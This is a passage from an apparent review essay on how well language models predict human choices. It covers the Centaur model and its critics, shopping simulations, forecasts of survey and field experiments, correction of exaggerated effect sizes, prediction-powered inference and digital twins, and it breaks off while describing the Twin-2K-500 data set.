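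Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. But its predictions were worse under all three changes than with the original text, so it was using at least some of what the changes removed.

The test with the false order is also weaker evidence than it seems. The text still included the participant's real choices, so it appeared to describe someone who had been told to press J but kept pressing other keys. A sensible forecaster would expect that person to keep ignoring the order. Removing the instructions has a similar problem, because the feedback in the garden task makes the participant's goal fairly clear. In the Live Science article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute said that the results shift the burden of proof but don't refute the general approach. The Centaur team had not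 answered Live Science's questions when the article appeared.

Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader test on 27 experiments. They used eight smaller models that they had trained on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur, and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed information:

`retention = (ln k − score with text removed) / (ln k − score with full text)`

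Here k is the number of options, so ln k is the score for guessing. If a model scores 0.44 on a choice between two options and 0.48 when some text is removed, its retention is (0.69 − 0.48) / (0.69 − 0.44), or 84 per cent.

That was the average retention when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. When they also replaced what participants saw and the feedback they received with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", retention fell to −12 per cent, which is worse than guessing. With only the past choices left, it was −26 per cent. So on most tasks, past choices alone were not enough.

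This is good evidence against the strongest version of the shortcut objection, although Oh and Gobet did not run the test on Centaur. A model that merely lacked information could score zero by guessing, so a negative score means that it assigned high probability to wrong answers. Part of the drop in scores probably comes from text unlike anything in the training data.

In another test, which is harder to explain away, they shuffled the earlier trials in a task where people choose the odd one out of three objects. The predictions hardly changed, as they should, because the order of those trials carries no information. Shuffling did change the predictions in a task about waiting for money, where each offer depends on the person's previous answer.

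### Prediction and explanation

Even if Centaur uses the right information, it may not use it the way people do. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that a theory of cognition has to propose mechanisms, such as how memory stores and retrieves things, and that Centaur proposes none. A theory also rules out some patterns of behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists of words better than short ones, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern as easily as the true one if it appeared in the data. They think Centaur is heading towards a unified model of behaviour, which is a different goal from a unified theory of the mind.

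The missing mechanisms also affect Centaur's forecasts. Human memory and reaction speed have limits, and nothing in Centaur's design imposes them. *Centaur: A model without a theory* (Bowers and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why the model behaves implausibly under simple changes to an experiment. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that Bowers's team found Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, when people commonly manage about seven, and could be prompted to respond in one millisecond. A psychologist who understood these limits would not have made either forecast, even without any data on lists that long.

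In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that producing the same answers as people is not evidence of producing them in the same way. They gave other language models a description of the task from Binz and colleagues' magic-carpet test, and some of these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur without any training on the task. These models could also match human brain scans about as well, which weakens Binz and colleagues' evidence that fine-tuning made Centaur's internal workings more like the brain's.

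In one study, participants watched players in simple economic games and predicted their moves. Some of the players were people, and others were artificial agents with matching statistics. Centaur was right about the people 64 per cent of the time and about the agents 35 per cent of the time. The original participants had also found the agents harder to predict. Binz, who thinks the result shows more than imitation, told The New York Times (2025) that Centaur has picked up on things that are important for human cognition. The result does show that Centaur is tuned to human behaviour in particular, but a model trained on millions of human choices might well show the same difference whatever its internal workings.

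The strongest reply to the critics is a case study in which Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve an ordinary theory. People had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Under a rule generated by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well but this rule did not. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert had rated it positively.

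Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. On a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, the original rule scored 181.7, the new one 71.7 and Centaur 72.5. The new rule is as accurate as Centaur and can be understood by a person. The researchers used Centaur to find where their existing explanation was wrong, though the new explanation didn't come from Centaur. Oh and Gobet recommend using such models in this way, to estimate how predictable people are on a given task and therefore how much a theory could still improve.

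### What fine-tuning adds

Fine-tuning on human choices helps partly because companies train their models for a different purpose. Binz's team studied this in a follow-up, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), using a larger data set, Psych-201, with about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. The team compared base models, which have learned only to predict text, with versions that developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason or process images.

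In almost every comparison, the further training made models worse at predicting human choices. The average decline was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it has grown over time. In Alibaba's Qwen family, the decline from instruction training rose from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. This is consistent with the models' overly rational forecasts of people's choices about gambles, since training in reasoning rewards correct answers and people often give incorrect ones.

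Fine-tuning on human choices improved Centaur's predictions by an average of 0.28 standard deviations on Psych-201 tasks that were absent from its training data.

How well the gain transfers to new tasks depends on the size of the model, but size made little difference in familiar experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models with between 135 million and 14 billion parameters on Psych-101, and tested eight of them on new participants in those experiments. Fine-tuning improved the score by 0.188 on average, while using a Qwen model over twenty times larger than the smallest improved it by 0.019. With enough adjustable parameters in the added layers, a model with 0.6 billion parameters matched Centaur, which has 70 billion.

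The same eight models' scores differed by no more than 0.028 on familiar experiments but by up to 0.244 on eighteen experiments outside Psych-101, where larger models were clearly better. Only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with no fine-tuning. For an unfamiliar task, a larger base model may therefore work better than a small fine-tuned one.

More data of the same kind probably won't solve this. Each doubling of the number of participants helped less than the last, and Oh and Gobet suspect that a wider range of experiments would help more. Psych-101 also draws heavily on educated people in rich Western countries, so a model trained on it could make the same mistake as the experts in Chapman and colleagues' study, who forecast students' choices well but the general public's badly.

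Neither Psych-101 nor Psych-201 tracks the same person across experiments, which makes it hard to learn what is stable about an individual. Researchers who tried Centaur as a base for digital twins got disappointing results. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) addresses the problem by training a model to predict a person's behaviour in one experiment from their behaviour in another. In one comparison, the model's score was 0.110 better than Centaur's, a sizeable improvement given that fine-tuning Llama to make Centaur gained 0.14.

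### Social science experiments

Most of Psych-101 consists of long series of similar choices. Many social science experiments instead assign people to different conditions, such as two versions of a message, and compare how the groups respond. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) used an automated process to build SocSci210, a data set of such experiments. It contains 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, along with demographic information.

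Kolluri and colleagues fine-tuned a family of models called Socrates on records of human choices. The best of these started from Qwen2.5-14B. When they held out entire studies, its predicted distributions of answers were 36 per cent closer to the human ones than the original Qwen model's, and 15 per cent closer than GPT-4o's. When they held out only some conditions of a study and trained on the rest, the improvement was 71 per cent.

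The larger figure comes from an easier task, because the model had already seen how people answered the same questions under other conditions. It is relevant to a company that has tested four versions of an advertisement and wants to forecast how people will respond to a fifth. The 36 per cent figure is the better guide for a researcher planning a new study. Both figures are relative improvements, so they don't show how accurate the forecasts were. If the original model's error were 0.50 on some scale, a 36 per cent reduction would leave an error of 0.32.

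Later work has also used the stricter test of holding out whole studies. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) draws on published experiments from five areas of management and psychology, using 63 studies for fine-tuning and holding out 15 others. Contamination is still possible because the base model's training text may have included the held-out studies.

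## Shopping choices

Shoppers mostly weigh quality against price, and rarely face stated odds. How much weight they give to quality and price depends on the occasion. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tested whether the occasion affects language models in the same way. It shifted the models' choices in the same direction as people's, but mostly not for the reason that the theory gives for people. This difference matters for forecasting sales at a new price.

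### Treats and chores

The theory comes from Pedro Bordalo and colleagues, who include Shleifer. It holds that shoppers first decide what kind of purchase they are making by comparing the situation with ones they remember. Jam in a farm shop resembles past treats, while jam in a convenience store resembles past chores. The kind of purchase then determines how much attention they pay to quality and to price:

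`value = α_Q × quality − α_P × price`

The weight on quality, α_Q, is larger for a treat, and the weight on price, α_P, is larger for a chore. Suppose a fancy jar costs $3 more than a standard one and is 3 points higher in quality. In the farm shop, the weights are 0.6 for quality and 0.4 for price, so the fancy jar scores 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6 higher than the standard one. In the convenience store, the weights are reversed, so the fancy jar scores 0.6 lower and the same shopper buys the standard one.

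Sun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write descriptions of 100 products, such as chef's knives and fishing reels, at five levels of price and quality. Each question offered a standard and a premium version. Most questions began with one of five kinds of cue, each with a treat version and a chore version:

- Reason for shopping: curiosity about an upgrade, or replacing something worn out.
- Shop: a page of staff picks, or a comparison page sorted by price.
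- Payment: a gift card, or an ordinary bank account.
- Justification: a reward after a demanding project, or nothing special.
- Focus: what the product will be like to use, or the practicalities of buying it.

The researchers put about 140,000 questions to 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Many were versions of a basic question with a higher premium price or a slightly different quality, which showed how sensitive each model was to price and quality.

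Every model chose the premium version more often after treat cues than after chore cues, on average more than twice as often. The justification cue had the largest effect and the payment cue the smallest.

If the theory also described the models, treat cues would make them less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Sun and colleagues could test this in ten models. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both shifts, while 62 per cent showed one, and in 12 per cent both shifts were reversed. Overall, 57 per cent of the individual shifts went in the human direction, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

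The models consistently preferred lower prices and higher quality, so their choices were not random. Cues affected them most when a product was not obviously a treat or a chore. Step-by-step reasoning produced both human-like shifts in all four models tested with it, but only for the focus cue, which nearly tells the model what to pay attention to.

A model that reproduces people's choices using the wrong decision rule can fail when prices change. For example, a simulated shopper might always use the convenience-store weights but add a bonus of 1.2 to the fancy jar in a farm shop. At current prices, it makes the same choices as the real shopper in both places. But if the price gap widens, the real shopper keeps buying the fancy jar at the farm shop until the gap reaches $4.50, while the simulated shopper stops at $4. The simulation would therefore give the wrong forecast for a gap of $4.25,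 despite having passed every earlier test.

Sun and colleagues based the human side of this comparison on the theory and earlier studies. They did not give people the same questions, so nobody knows how many people would show both shifts with these products and cues. Each question ended with "Which option should I choose?", so the models were giving advice rather than predicting what people would buy.

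### What happens when the price changes

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) asked 1,000 Americans whether they would buy 40 supermarket products at prices from zero to twice the usual price, and asked GPT-4o mini similar questions. People became less willing to buy as the price rose. The model became more willing at first and then less, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

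The prompt gave only the product and its price, so the model had to assume everything else. When Gui and Toubia asked it to fill in the missing details, a higher price for the product led it to give higher prices for competing products and for the customer's last purchase. Those prices tend to move together in real shops, but a pricing experiment is meant to measure the effect of changing one price while the others stay the same. A high price puts people off less if everything else is more expensive too.

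Adding demographic details helped only partly. Listing competitors' prices in the prompt creates another problem, because it highlights information that a real shopper might ignore. Gui and Toubia had more success by stating in the prompt how the experiment varied the price, which researchers normally hide from human participants. This improved the predictions of every model they tested.

### What people say they would buy

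Gui and Toubia's participants didn't spend any money, and neither did those in a well-known study by Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025) used 57 surveys of 9,300 Americans in total about ideas for personal care products. In each survey, 150 to 400 people rated how likely they were to buy one product, from 1 to 5. The surveys were a company's own market research, so the models had probably not seen the results in training.

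GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash played the participants, using details such as age and income. When the researchers asked for a number, the models usually answered 3, while most people had answered 4 or 5. The researchers therefore asked for a short written reaction and converted it into ratings:

1. A separate model turns the reaction into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
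2. It does the same for five reference statements, one for each rating, ranging from an unlikely purchase to a likely one.
3. A program measures how similar the reaction is to each statement, subtracts the lowest similarity from all five, and scales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

For example, similarities of 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.58 become probabilities of 0, 8, 20, 40 and 32 per cent for ratings 1 to 5. The method keeps some of the ambiguity of a reaction like "I'd probably buy it", which could be a 4 or a 5. The researchers averaged the results over six sets of reference statements.

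With this method, GPT-4o reached what Maier and colleagues call 90 per cent of human test-retest reliability. They compared each product's average rating in the human and simulated surveys, and found a correlation of 0.72 across the 57 products. They then split the human participants into random halves 2,000 times and correlated one half's averages with the other's, which gave roughly 0.8. The 90 per cent is the correlation between human and simulated ratings divided by the correlation between the human halves, not the share of answers or purchases that GPT-4o predicted correctly.

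This ceiling is too low, because both halves of a human panel contain random noise. A forecaster who knew each product's true average would correlate with one half at about 0.89, the square root of 0.8. GPT-4o's score is closer to 80 per cent of that higher ceiling, which is still a good result for a model with no training on the surveys. A conventional machine-learning program trained on half of the surveys, using only demographics and broad product features, scored 65 per cent on the original measure.

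The written reactions mainly made the spread of ratings more realistic, but did not always improve the ranking of products. When GPT-4o saw only a text description of each product, asking it directly for a number gave a score of 90 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the new method.

A realistic spread of ratings is also weak evidence that a model ranks products correctly. When the researchers removed the demographic details, Gemini's ratings matched the human distribution more closely, but its score for ranking products fell from 92 to 50 per cent, even with the best set of reference statements.

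Maier and colleagues adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit these 57 surveys, so the method may do worse on other surveys. They also expect it to fail for products people have rarely discussed online.

The largest omission is that the survey did not measure actual purchases. The average human rating was 4 out of 5 and hardly varied between products. Taken literally, these ratings mean that people would probably buy nearly everything they were shown. But people can say they would buy a product without spending any money, while a real purchase uses up money and competes with products they already own. A perfect simulation of the survey would therefore overstate demand as much as the survey does.

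### Recorded sales

Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, used real sales data for 100 of the best-selling trousers in H&M's online shop, each sold at five or more prices within a year. GPT-5-mini estimated how likely each of 50 types of customer was to buy each product at a given price. Huang and Wang then used past sales to estimate how common each type was, added a type that never buys, and corrected the model's probabilities where they were generally too high or too low.

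The corrected simulation predicted daily sales best overall among the models compared. As with Marantz and Plonsky's lotteries, the language model's answers were useful once they were rescaled using human data. But the data set leaves out days on which a product sold nothing, so it contains little information about prices that put everyone off. H&M also chose the prices, and may have cut them when demand was already falling.

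### Predicting the next click

The most demanding tests require a model to predict a particular shopper's next action. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used ShopCART, a data set of 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions. Given the pages a shopper had seen and their actions so far, the model had to predict the next action exactly, including the words of a search or the product clicked. The best model without fine-tuning, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.9 per cent of the time. A much smaller Qwen model reached 17.3 per cent after fine-tuning on other sessions.

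Shoppers took 199,100 actions after their opening searches, and 27,433 of these were closing the window. A program that always predicted that the shopper would close the window would therefore be right about 14 per cent of the time, slightly more often than DeepSeek-R1. Lu and colleagues averaged accuracy over sessions, which would probably raise this program's score, because closing the window is a larger share of the actions in short sessions.

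The models did no better at predicting how sessions would end. Lu and colleagues scored this with F1, which is high only if a model catches most purchases without predicting many that never happen. DeepSeek-R1 scored 20 per cent and the fine-tuned Qwen model 34 per cent. In the data, 14 per cent of sessions ended in a purchase. If the test sessions were typical, always predicting a purchase would score about 24 per cent, which is higher than DeepSeek-R1's score.

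Models without fine-tuning bought too often and rarely gave up. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because developers train models to complete tasks. These models also failed to predict ordinary human slips and corrections. For example, one shopper searched for "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling. The fine-tuned model predicted the correction, while Claude predicted a click on a product.

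Later methods have raised accuracy on ShopCART and on *OPeRA* (2025), a smaller data set with 527 sessions after filtering. *Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) reports 25.7 per cent accuracy on *OPeRA* for Claude Opus 4.6, using a model-inferred description of each shopper. *ShopMind* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has a model track the shopper's beliefs, doubts and intentions. The model proposes four possible actions and predicts where each would lead, and a second model trained on real sessions helps to choose between them.

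| Exact next action (per cent) | *OPeRA* | ShopCART |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, in Lu and colleagues | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen, in Lu and colleagues | 35.1 | 17.3 |
| Simple prompting, in Hou and colleagues | 6.1 | 7.0 |
| Customer-R1, in Hou and colleagues | 27.8 | 28.0 |
| ShopMind, in Hou and colleagues | 41.2 | 31.3 |

The two teams' tests differ, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Exact accuracy can also be misleading. Customer-R1, an earlier method that Hou and colleagues tested for comparison, came within about three points of ShopMind on ShopCART without correctly predicting a single purchase. Much of its score probably came from predicting when people would leave, which it did very well.

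Exact prediction may also be the wrong goal. Tang, Mi and colleagues (*Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, 2026) point out that shoppers often do things by accident, such as scrolling too far and going back. Nobody has measured how closely shoppers would repeat their own sessions, so it is unknown how accurate predictions could get in practice.

Individual shoppers are hard for both models and people to predict. In *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked models and three people to predict what users of the Chinese video platform Kuaishou would do, based on their past activity. For shopping actions such as adding a product to the cart or buying it, the best model had an F1 score of 36 per cent, and the people averaged 41 per cent on a sample of the tasks. A user's own history does help, since replacing it with another user's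 roughly halved one model's F1 score in a separate test.

Forecasts for whole groups of shoppers look more promising. When Hou and colleagues let ShopMind run entire sessions by itself, its purchase rate was within 4 percentage points of the real one on all three data sets. With simple prompting, the error was 28 to 48 points. A shop with real sessions to train on could therefore use such a simulation to get a useful estimate of how many visitors will buy, even though the simulation usually gets the next click wrong.

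## Forecasting the results of behavioural experiments

Forecasting a behavioural experiment usually means predicting its treatment effect, which is how much an intervention changes the average response compared with a control group. A model can misjudge many individuals and still predict this effect correctly if its errors cancel out. *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, Nature, 2026) tested such forecasts on 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants. OpenAI's GPT-4 was about as good as pooled human forecasters at predicting which treatments would have larger effects, but it overestimated how large the effects would be.

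### From simulated answers to a treatment effect

In each experiment, researchers randomly assigned people in a nationally representative sample to see different material, then asked them all the same questions. They also preregistered the experiments by recording their plans in advance. This makes it harder to report only the analyses that worked, so predicting these results is a fairer test than predicting typical published findings.

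Ashokkumar and colleagues turned each experiment into a simulation:

1. They wrote descriptions of imaginary participants who together resembled the American population.
2. They gave GPT-4 a description, the material from one condition and the survey question, and asked how that person would answer.
3. They averaged the simulated answers in each condition.
4. They subtracted one average from the other to get the predicted treatment effect.

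Suppose people simulated by GPT-4 rate their willingness to get vaccinated at an average of 66 out of 100 after reading a message and 60 without it. The predicted effect is 6 points. If the real averages are 51 and 48, the real effect is 3 points. GPT-4's average is 12 points too high even without the message, but subtracting one average from the other removes that error and leaves only the 3-point error in the message's effect. A model can therefore forecast an experiment fairly well even if it is a poor substitute for an opinion poll.

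Simulating more people doesn't remove the remaining error. Ten thousand simulated participants would give a very precise estimate of GPT-4's prediction, but the prediction would still be 6 when the truth is 3. For the same reason, a statistically significant difference between two simulated groups is not evidence that the treatment works on people.

### Accuracy compared with human forecasters

*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and real effects. It includes 476 effects, while the published version includes 469.

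The human benchmark was the average of many people's forecasts, which is hard to beat because individual errors partly cancel. If forecasters are typically off by 6 points in unrelated directions, the average of nine forecasts is typically off by only 2. Real forecasters share some misconceptions, so averaging reduces their error by less than this.

GPT-4 and people also seem to make partly different mistakes. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the Nature paper that combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

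Contamination doesn't explain the result. Many of the studies came out after GPT-4's training data ended, and the correlation remained high for those that nobody had published or posted online by then. In the earlier version, the correlation for unpublished studies was 0.90.

In a smaller study, *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 119 experts at forecasting the results of a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the real effect sizes, compared with 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

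The difference between 0.89 and 0.87 is too small to show that GPT-4 was better than the experts, especially as all the effects came from one experiment, where a forecaster who guesses the main pattern gets many effects right at once. The difference between the two models is much more informative, because it shows that a good result for one model may not hold for another. In a second study by Lippert and colleagues, university participants' forecasts became significantly more accurate when they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4.

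### Inflated effect sizes

Bickley estimates that GPT-4's predicted effects are around twice the size of the real ones. Correlation doesn't measure this error, but rescaling the predictions can correct it, as in the invented example below, where effects are in percentage points.

| Message | Real effect | Forecast | Forecast × 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 1.5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 2.5 |
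| D | 4 | 8 | 4 |

The forecasts put the four messages in the right order and have a 0.96 correlation with the real effects. But they are off by 2.5 points on average, as much as the average real effect. Halving each forecast reduces the average error to 0.25 points without changing the order or the correlation.

The multiplier has to come from experiments with known results. The one that minimises the squared error is:

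`multiplier = sum of (forecast × real effect) / sum of (forecast²)`

For the four messages, this is 58 / 114, or about 0.51. A researcher would calculate the ratio from past experiments and apply it to a new one, which works only if the exaggeration is similar in both. If a model's forecasts are double the real effects of political messages but triple those of health reminders, halving them all will still overstate the reminders' effects by 50 per cent. Rescaling also can't correct a forecast that has the wrong direction, because half of a predicted gain is still a gain even if the message actually backfires.

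Uncorrected forecasts are particularly risky for deciding how many people to recruit, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size. Under the usual conventions, an experiment needs about 400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the forecast is 0.2 but the real effect is 0.1, the experiment needs about 1,600 per group, and a researcher who recruited 400 per group would have only about a 29 per cent chance of detecting the effect.

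Models may exaggerate effects partly because they process every word of a message, while real participants skim, get distracted or have already made up their minds. If half of the participants ignore a message, its average effect is half what it would be if everyone read it attentively.

### Megastudies

A megastudy tests many treatments at the same time in one large sample and measures the same outcome for each. For example, researchers might send dozens of different reminders to gym members and count everyone's visits. Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 15 megastudies with 606 effects. GPT-4's predictions correlated with the real results less strongly than in the main archive, but about as strongly as pooled expert forecasts did.

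Lower correlations don't necessarily mean larger errors. The treatments in a megastudy often have similar effects, since they all aim at the same outcome, and small differences are harder to rank. If a model's errors are unrelated to the real effects, the correlation is:

`r = spread of real effects / √(spread of real effects² + spread of errors²)`

If the errors have a standard deviation of 3 points and the real effects have one of 5 points, the correlation is 0.86. If the real effects have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the same errors give a correlation of 0.32.

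But the lower correlation still applies to someone choosing between similar treatments. Suppose the real effects of ten treatments follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. Picking the best treatment would gain about 1.5 points on average over picking one at random. Picking the treatment a model predicts will work best would gain about 0.5 points if the model's correlation is 0.32. That may be worthwhile because a simulation costs little, but researchers would still need to test several treatments on people.

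### Useful and harmful applications

Ashokkumar and colleagues surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and used their archives to assess several of them. The uses include pilot testing, in which researchers refine an experiment through simulation before paying participants, selecting which interventions to test, and identifying published effects that need replication. If a study reports a large effect and a model predicts almost none, the original result may be a fluke, or it may be real but surprising, so the disagreement is a reason to repeat the experiment but not to dismiss its result.

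They assessed the risks of bias and misuse. According to Bickley, the model did broadly well across demographic groups but was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples. An agency planning a campaign for a minority group should therefore be wary of relying on accuracy figures for the whole population.

Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could be misused to identify social media content likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model may refuse to write such content but still help someone find the most effective messages in an existing set. He suggests that developers may need safeguards against ranking and targeting harmful messages as well as writing them. These safeguards would be hard to design because a health agency might ask for the same ranking to decide which false claims to rebut first.

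### Effects that differ between people

A forecast of the average effect can hide differences between groups. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 4 points among younger people and lowers it by 2 among older people. If the two groups are the same size, the average effect is a gain of 1 point, which describes neither group. Researchers call this an interaction, because the effect of the treatment (the message) depends on another variable (age).

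Interactions seem harder for models to reproduce than main effects. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues, who repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions, and it distorted the effect sizes.

Some of the missing interactions may not exist in people either. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so measuring it takes a much larger sample than measuring an average effect, and original studies are more likely to get it wrong. Still, a success rate of 47 per cent is too low to justify using a simulation to decide who should receive which message.

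### Experiments outside surveys

Most of this evidence concerns what people write in surveys. Field experiments measure what they do in ordinary life, such as whether they pay a bill or give to charity. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) describes an automated system that forecast the results of 276 field experiments from the economics literature and was right 78 per cent of the time. It was less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *Simulating Public Opinion* also reports about 78 per cent accuracy for GPT-4 on 319 published field experiments, though the model did worse on studies of gender and studies outside Western countries.

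Whether 78 per cent is an impressive score depends on the baseline. Random guessing would score 50 per cent with two possible outcomes and 33 per cent with three, but always predicting that the intervention works could score much higher. Researchers usually test interventions they expect to work, and journals tend to prefer studies in which the intervention worked. If 70 per cent of published experiments had the intended effect, always predicting success would score 70 per cent, and 78 per cent would be only a small improvement.

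The results of published field experiments are also more likely to be in a model's training data than those of the unpublished surveys that Ashokkumar and colleagues used. And correctly predicting the direction of an effect doesn't show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

### When the treatment changes the imagined situation

Random assignment makes an experiment informative because it gives the treatment and control groups the same mix of people and circumstances, apart from chance differences. A simulation can lose this property. In Gui and Toubia's pricing study, for example, the model treated a higher price for one product as a sign that its competitors' prices were higher too. The same problem applies to any treatment that suggests something about the person or situation.

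Let u stand for everything that the prompt leaves out, such as a person's habits. For a treatment t, an experiment and a simulation measure different averages:

`experiment: sum over u of P(u) × (average response of people with u to t)`

`simulation: sum over u of P(u | t) × (average response of people with u to t)`

The probability of each u is the same in every condition of the experiment, but in the simulation it can change with the treatment t, because the model uses t as a clue to u.

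In an invented trial of tax reminders, half of the taxpayers are forgetful, and a reminder raises the share of them who pay on time from 40 to 60 per cent. The other half are punctual, and 90 per cent pay on time with or without a reminder. A real experiment would find that reminders raise on-time payment from 65 to 75 per cent overall. But a model might infer that someone who gets a reminder is probably forgetful. If it assumes that 80 per cent of recipients are forgetful, it will predict that 66 per cent of recipients pay on time, a gain of 1 point instead of 10, even though its predictions for each kind of taxpayer are correct.

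Gui and Toubia's remedy of telling the model how the experiment assigns treatments may help here too. A researcher could also describe all the conditions in one prompt and ask the model to predict the difference between them, instead of simulating individuals.

Ashokkumar and colleagues compared their predictions with real experiments, so their results already reflect any error this problem caused. The error was evidently too small to ruin the predicted ranking of treatments. But a model can probably infer less about a person from a survey message shown to a random sample than from a reminder sent to a taxpayer. High accuracy in survey experiments is therefore only weak evidence that the same method will work for prices, fines or reminders.

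### Tests with newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023. Newer models are harder to test fairly, Hewitt says in Miller (2025), *Social Science Moves In Silico*, because their training data includes more of the recent studies and some of them can search the web for results. He suggests that researchers may need an archive of unpublished studies that have never been online.

Another option is to test models on very recent experiments. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, reports that Eva Vivalt found models surprisingly accurate at forecasting randomised trials that were preregistered with the American Economic Association and published in 2026. These trials extend the evidence beyond survey experiments, and their late publication dates reduce the risk of contamination. Some risk remains because economists often circulate their results as working papers long before publication.

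Recht doubts that simulated people can measure public opinion, but he considers models excellent at prediction and thinks the real disagreements are about measurement and interpretation. The distinction matters because a forecast can be checked against what happens, whereas a simulated survey offered as a measurement can be checked only by also surveying real people.

### Combining forecasts with human data

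Hullman and colleagues distinguish two strategies for getting valid results from simulated participants. The first is to improve the simulation, for instance through better prompts or fine-tuning, until its answers seem interchangeable with human ones. This can be good enough for exploring ideas, but it offers no statistical guarantee. The second is to collect some human data and use it to correct the simulation's errors.

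Miller describes a version of the second strategy developed by the sociologist David Broska. Researchers run a small experiment with people and the same experiment with a model, then combine them using a method called prediction-powered inference. One way to write the estimate is:

`combined effect = H − b × (S_small − S_large)`

H is the effect among the human participants. S_small is the effect in simulated answers for the same participants, and S_large is the effect in a much larger simulated sample from the same population. The weight b sets how much influence the simulation has.

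Suppose an experiment with 400 people finds an effect of 4.5 points. Simulated answers for the same 400 people give an effect of 8.5, and 10,000 simulated people give 8. The model exaggerates the effect both times, so subtracting 8 from 8.5 cancels most of the exaggeration. The remaining 0.5 suggests that, by chance, the 400 people made the treatment look slightly better than it is. With b set to 1, the researchers subtract the full 0.5 from 4.5 and get a combined estimate of 4 points. With b at 0.5 they get 4.25, and with b at 0 they ignore the model and keep 4.5.

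The best value of b depends on how closely the simulated answers follow the real ones. If they follow them poorly, a large b adds noise instead of removing it. With the best b and a very large simulated sample, the gain in precision is equivalent to increasing the number of human participants from n to:

`n / (1 − ρ²)`

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated answers from individuals in the same condition. The 400 participants are equivalent to about 440 if ρ is 0.3 and 625 if it is 0.6. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 does not show how large this gain would be, because it compares effects across experiments, not answers across people. A model that ranks treatments very well may therefore barely reduce the number of participants needed.

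*Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* studies a related approach that keeps all the human participants and treats the model's predictions as extra measurements. The model can predict each person's answer from information collected before the treatment. If the treatment group happens to contain more people who already favoured vaccines, the predictions will reflect this and researchers can adjust for it. Random assignment keeps the estimate unbiased even when the predictions are poor. But a question about vaccines at the start of the survey might allow the same adjustment, in which case the model would add little.

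## Copies of individual people

A digital twin is supposed to answer as one particular person would, which is harder than forecasting an average effect. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far, which compared people with their twins on 164 outcomes in 19 new preregistered studies. The twins were barely more accurate than a model given no information about the person, and only slightly better at telling people apart.

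### How the study worked

The twins were based on a public data set described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, 2025). It covers 2,058 Americans, who spent an average of 2.42 hours answering about 500 questions over four waves of surveys. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), 279 of the questions came from personality tests, 85 measured cognitive abilities and 48 came from behavioural economics experiments. The rest covered demographics, economic preferences and whether people would buy certain products.

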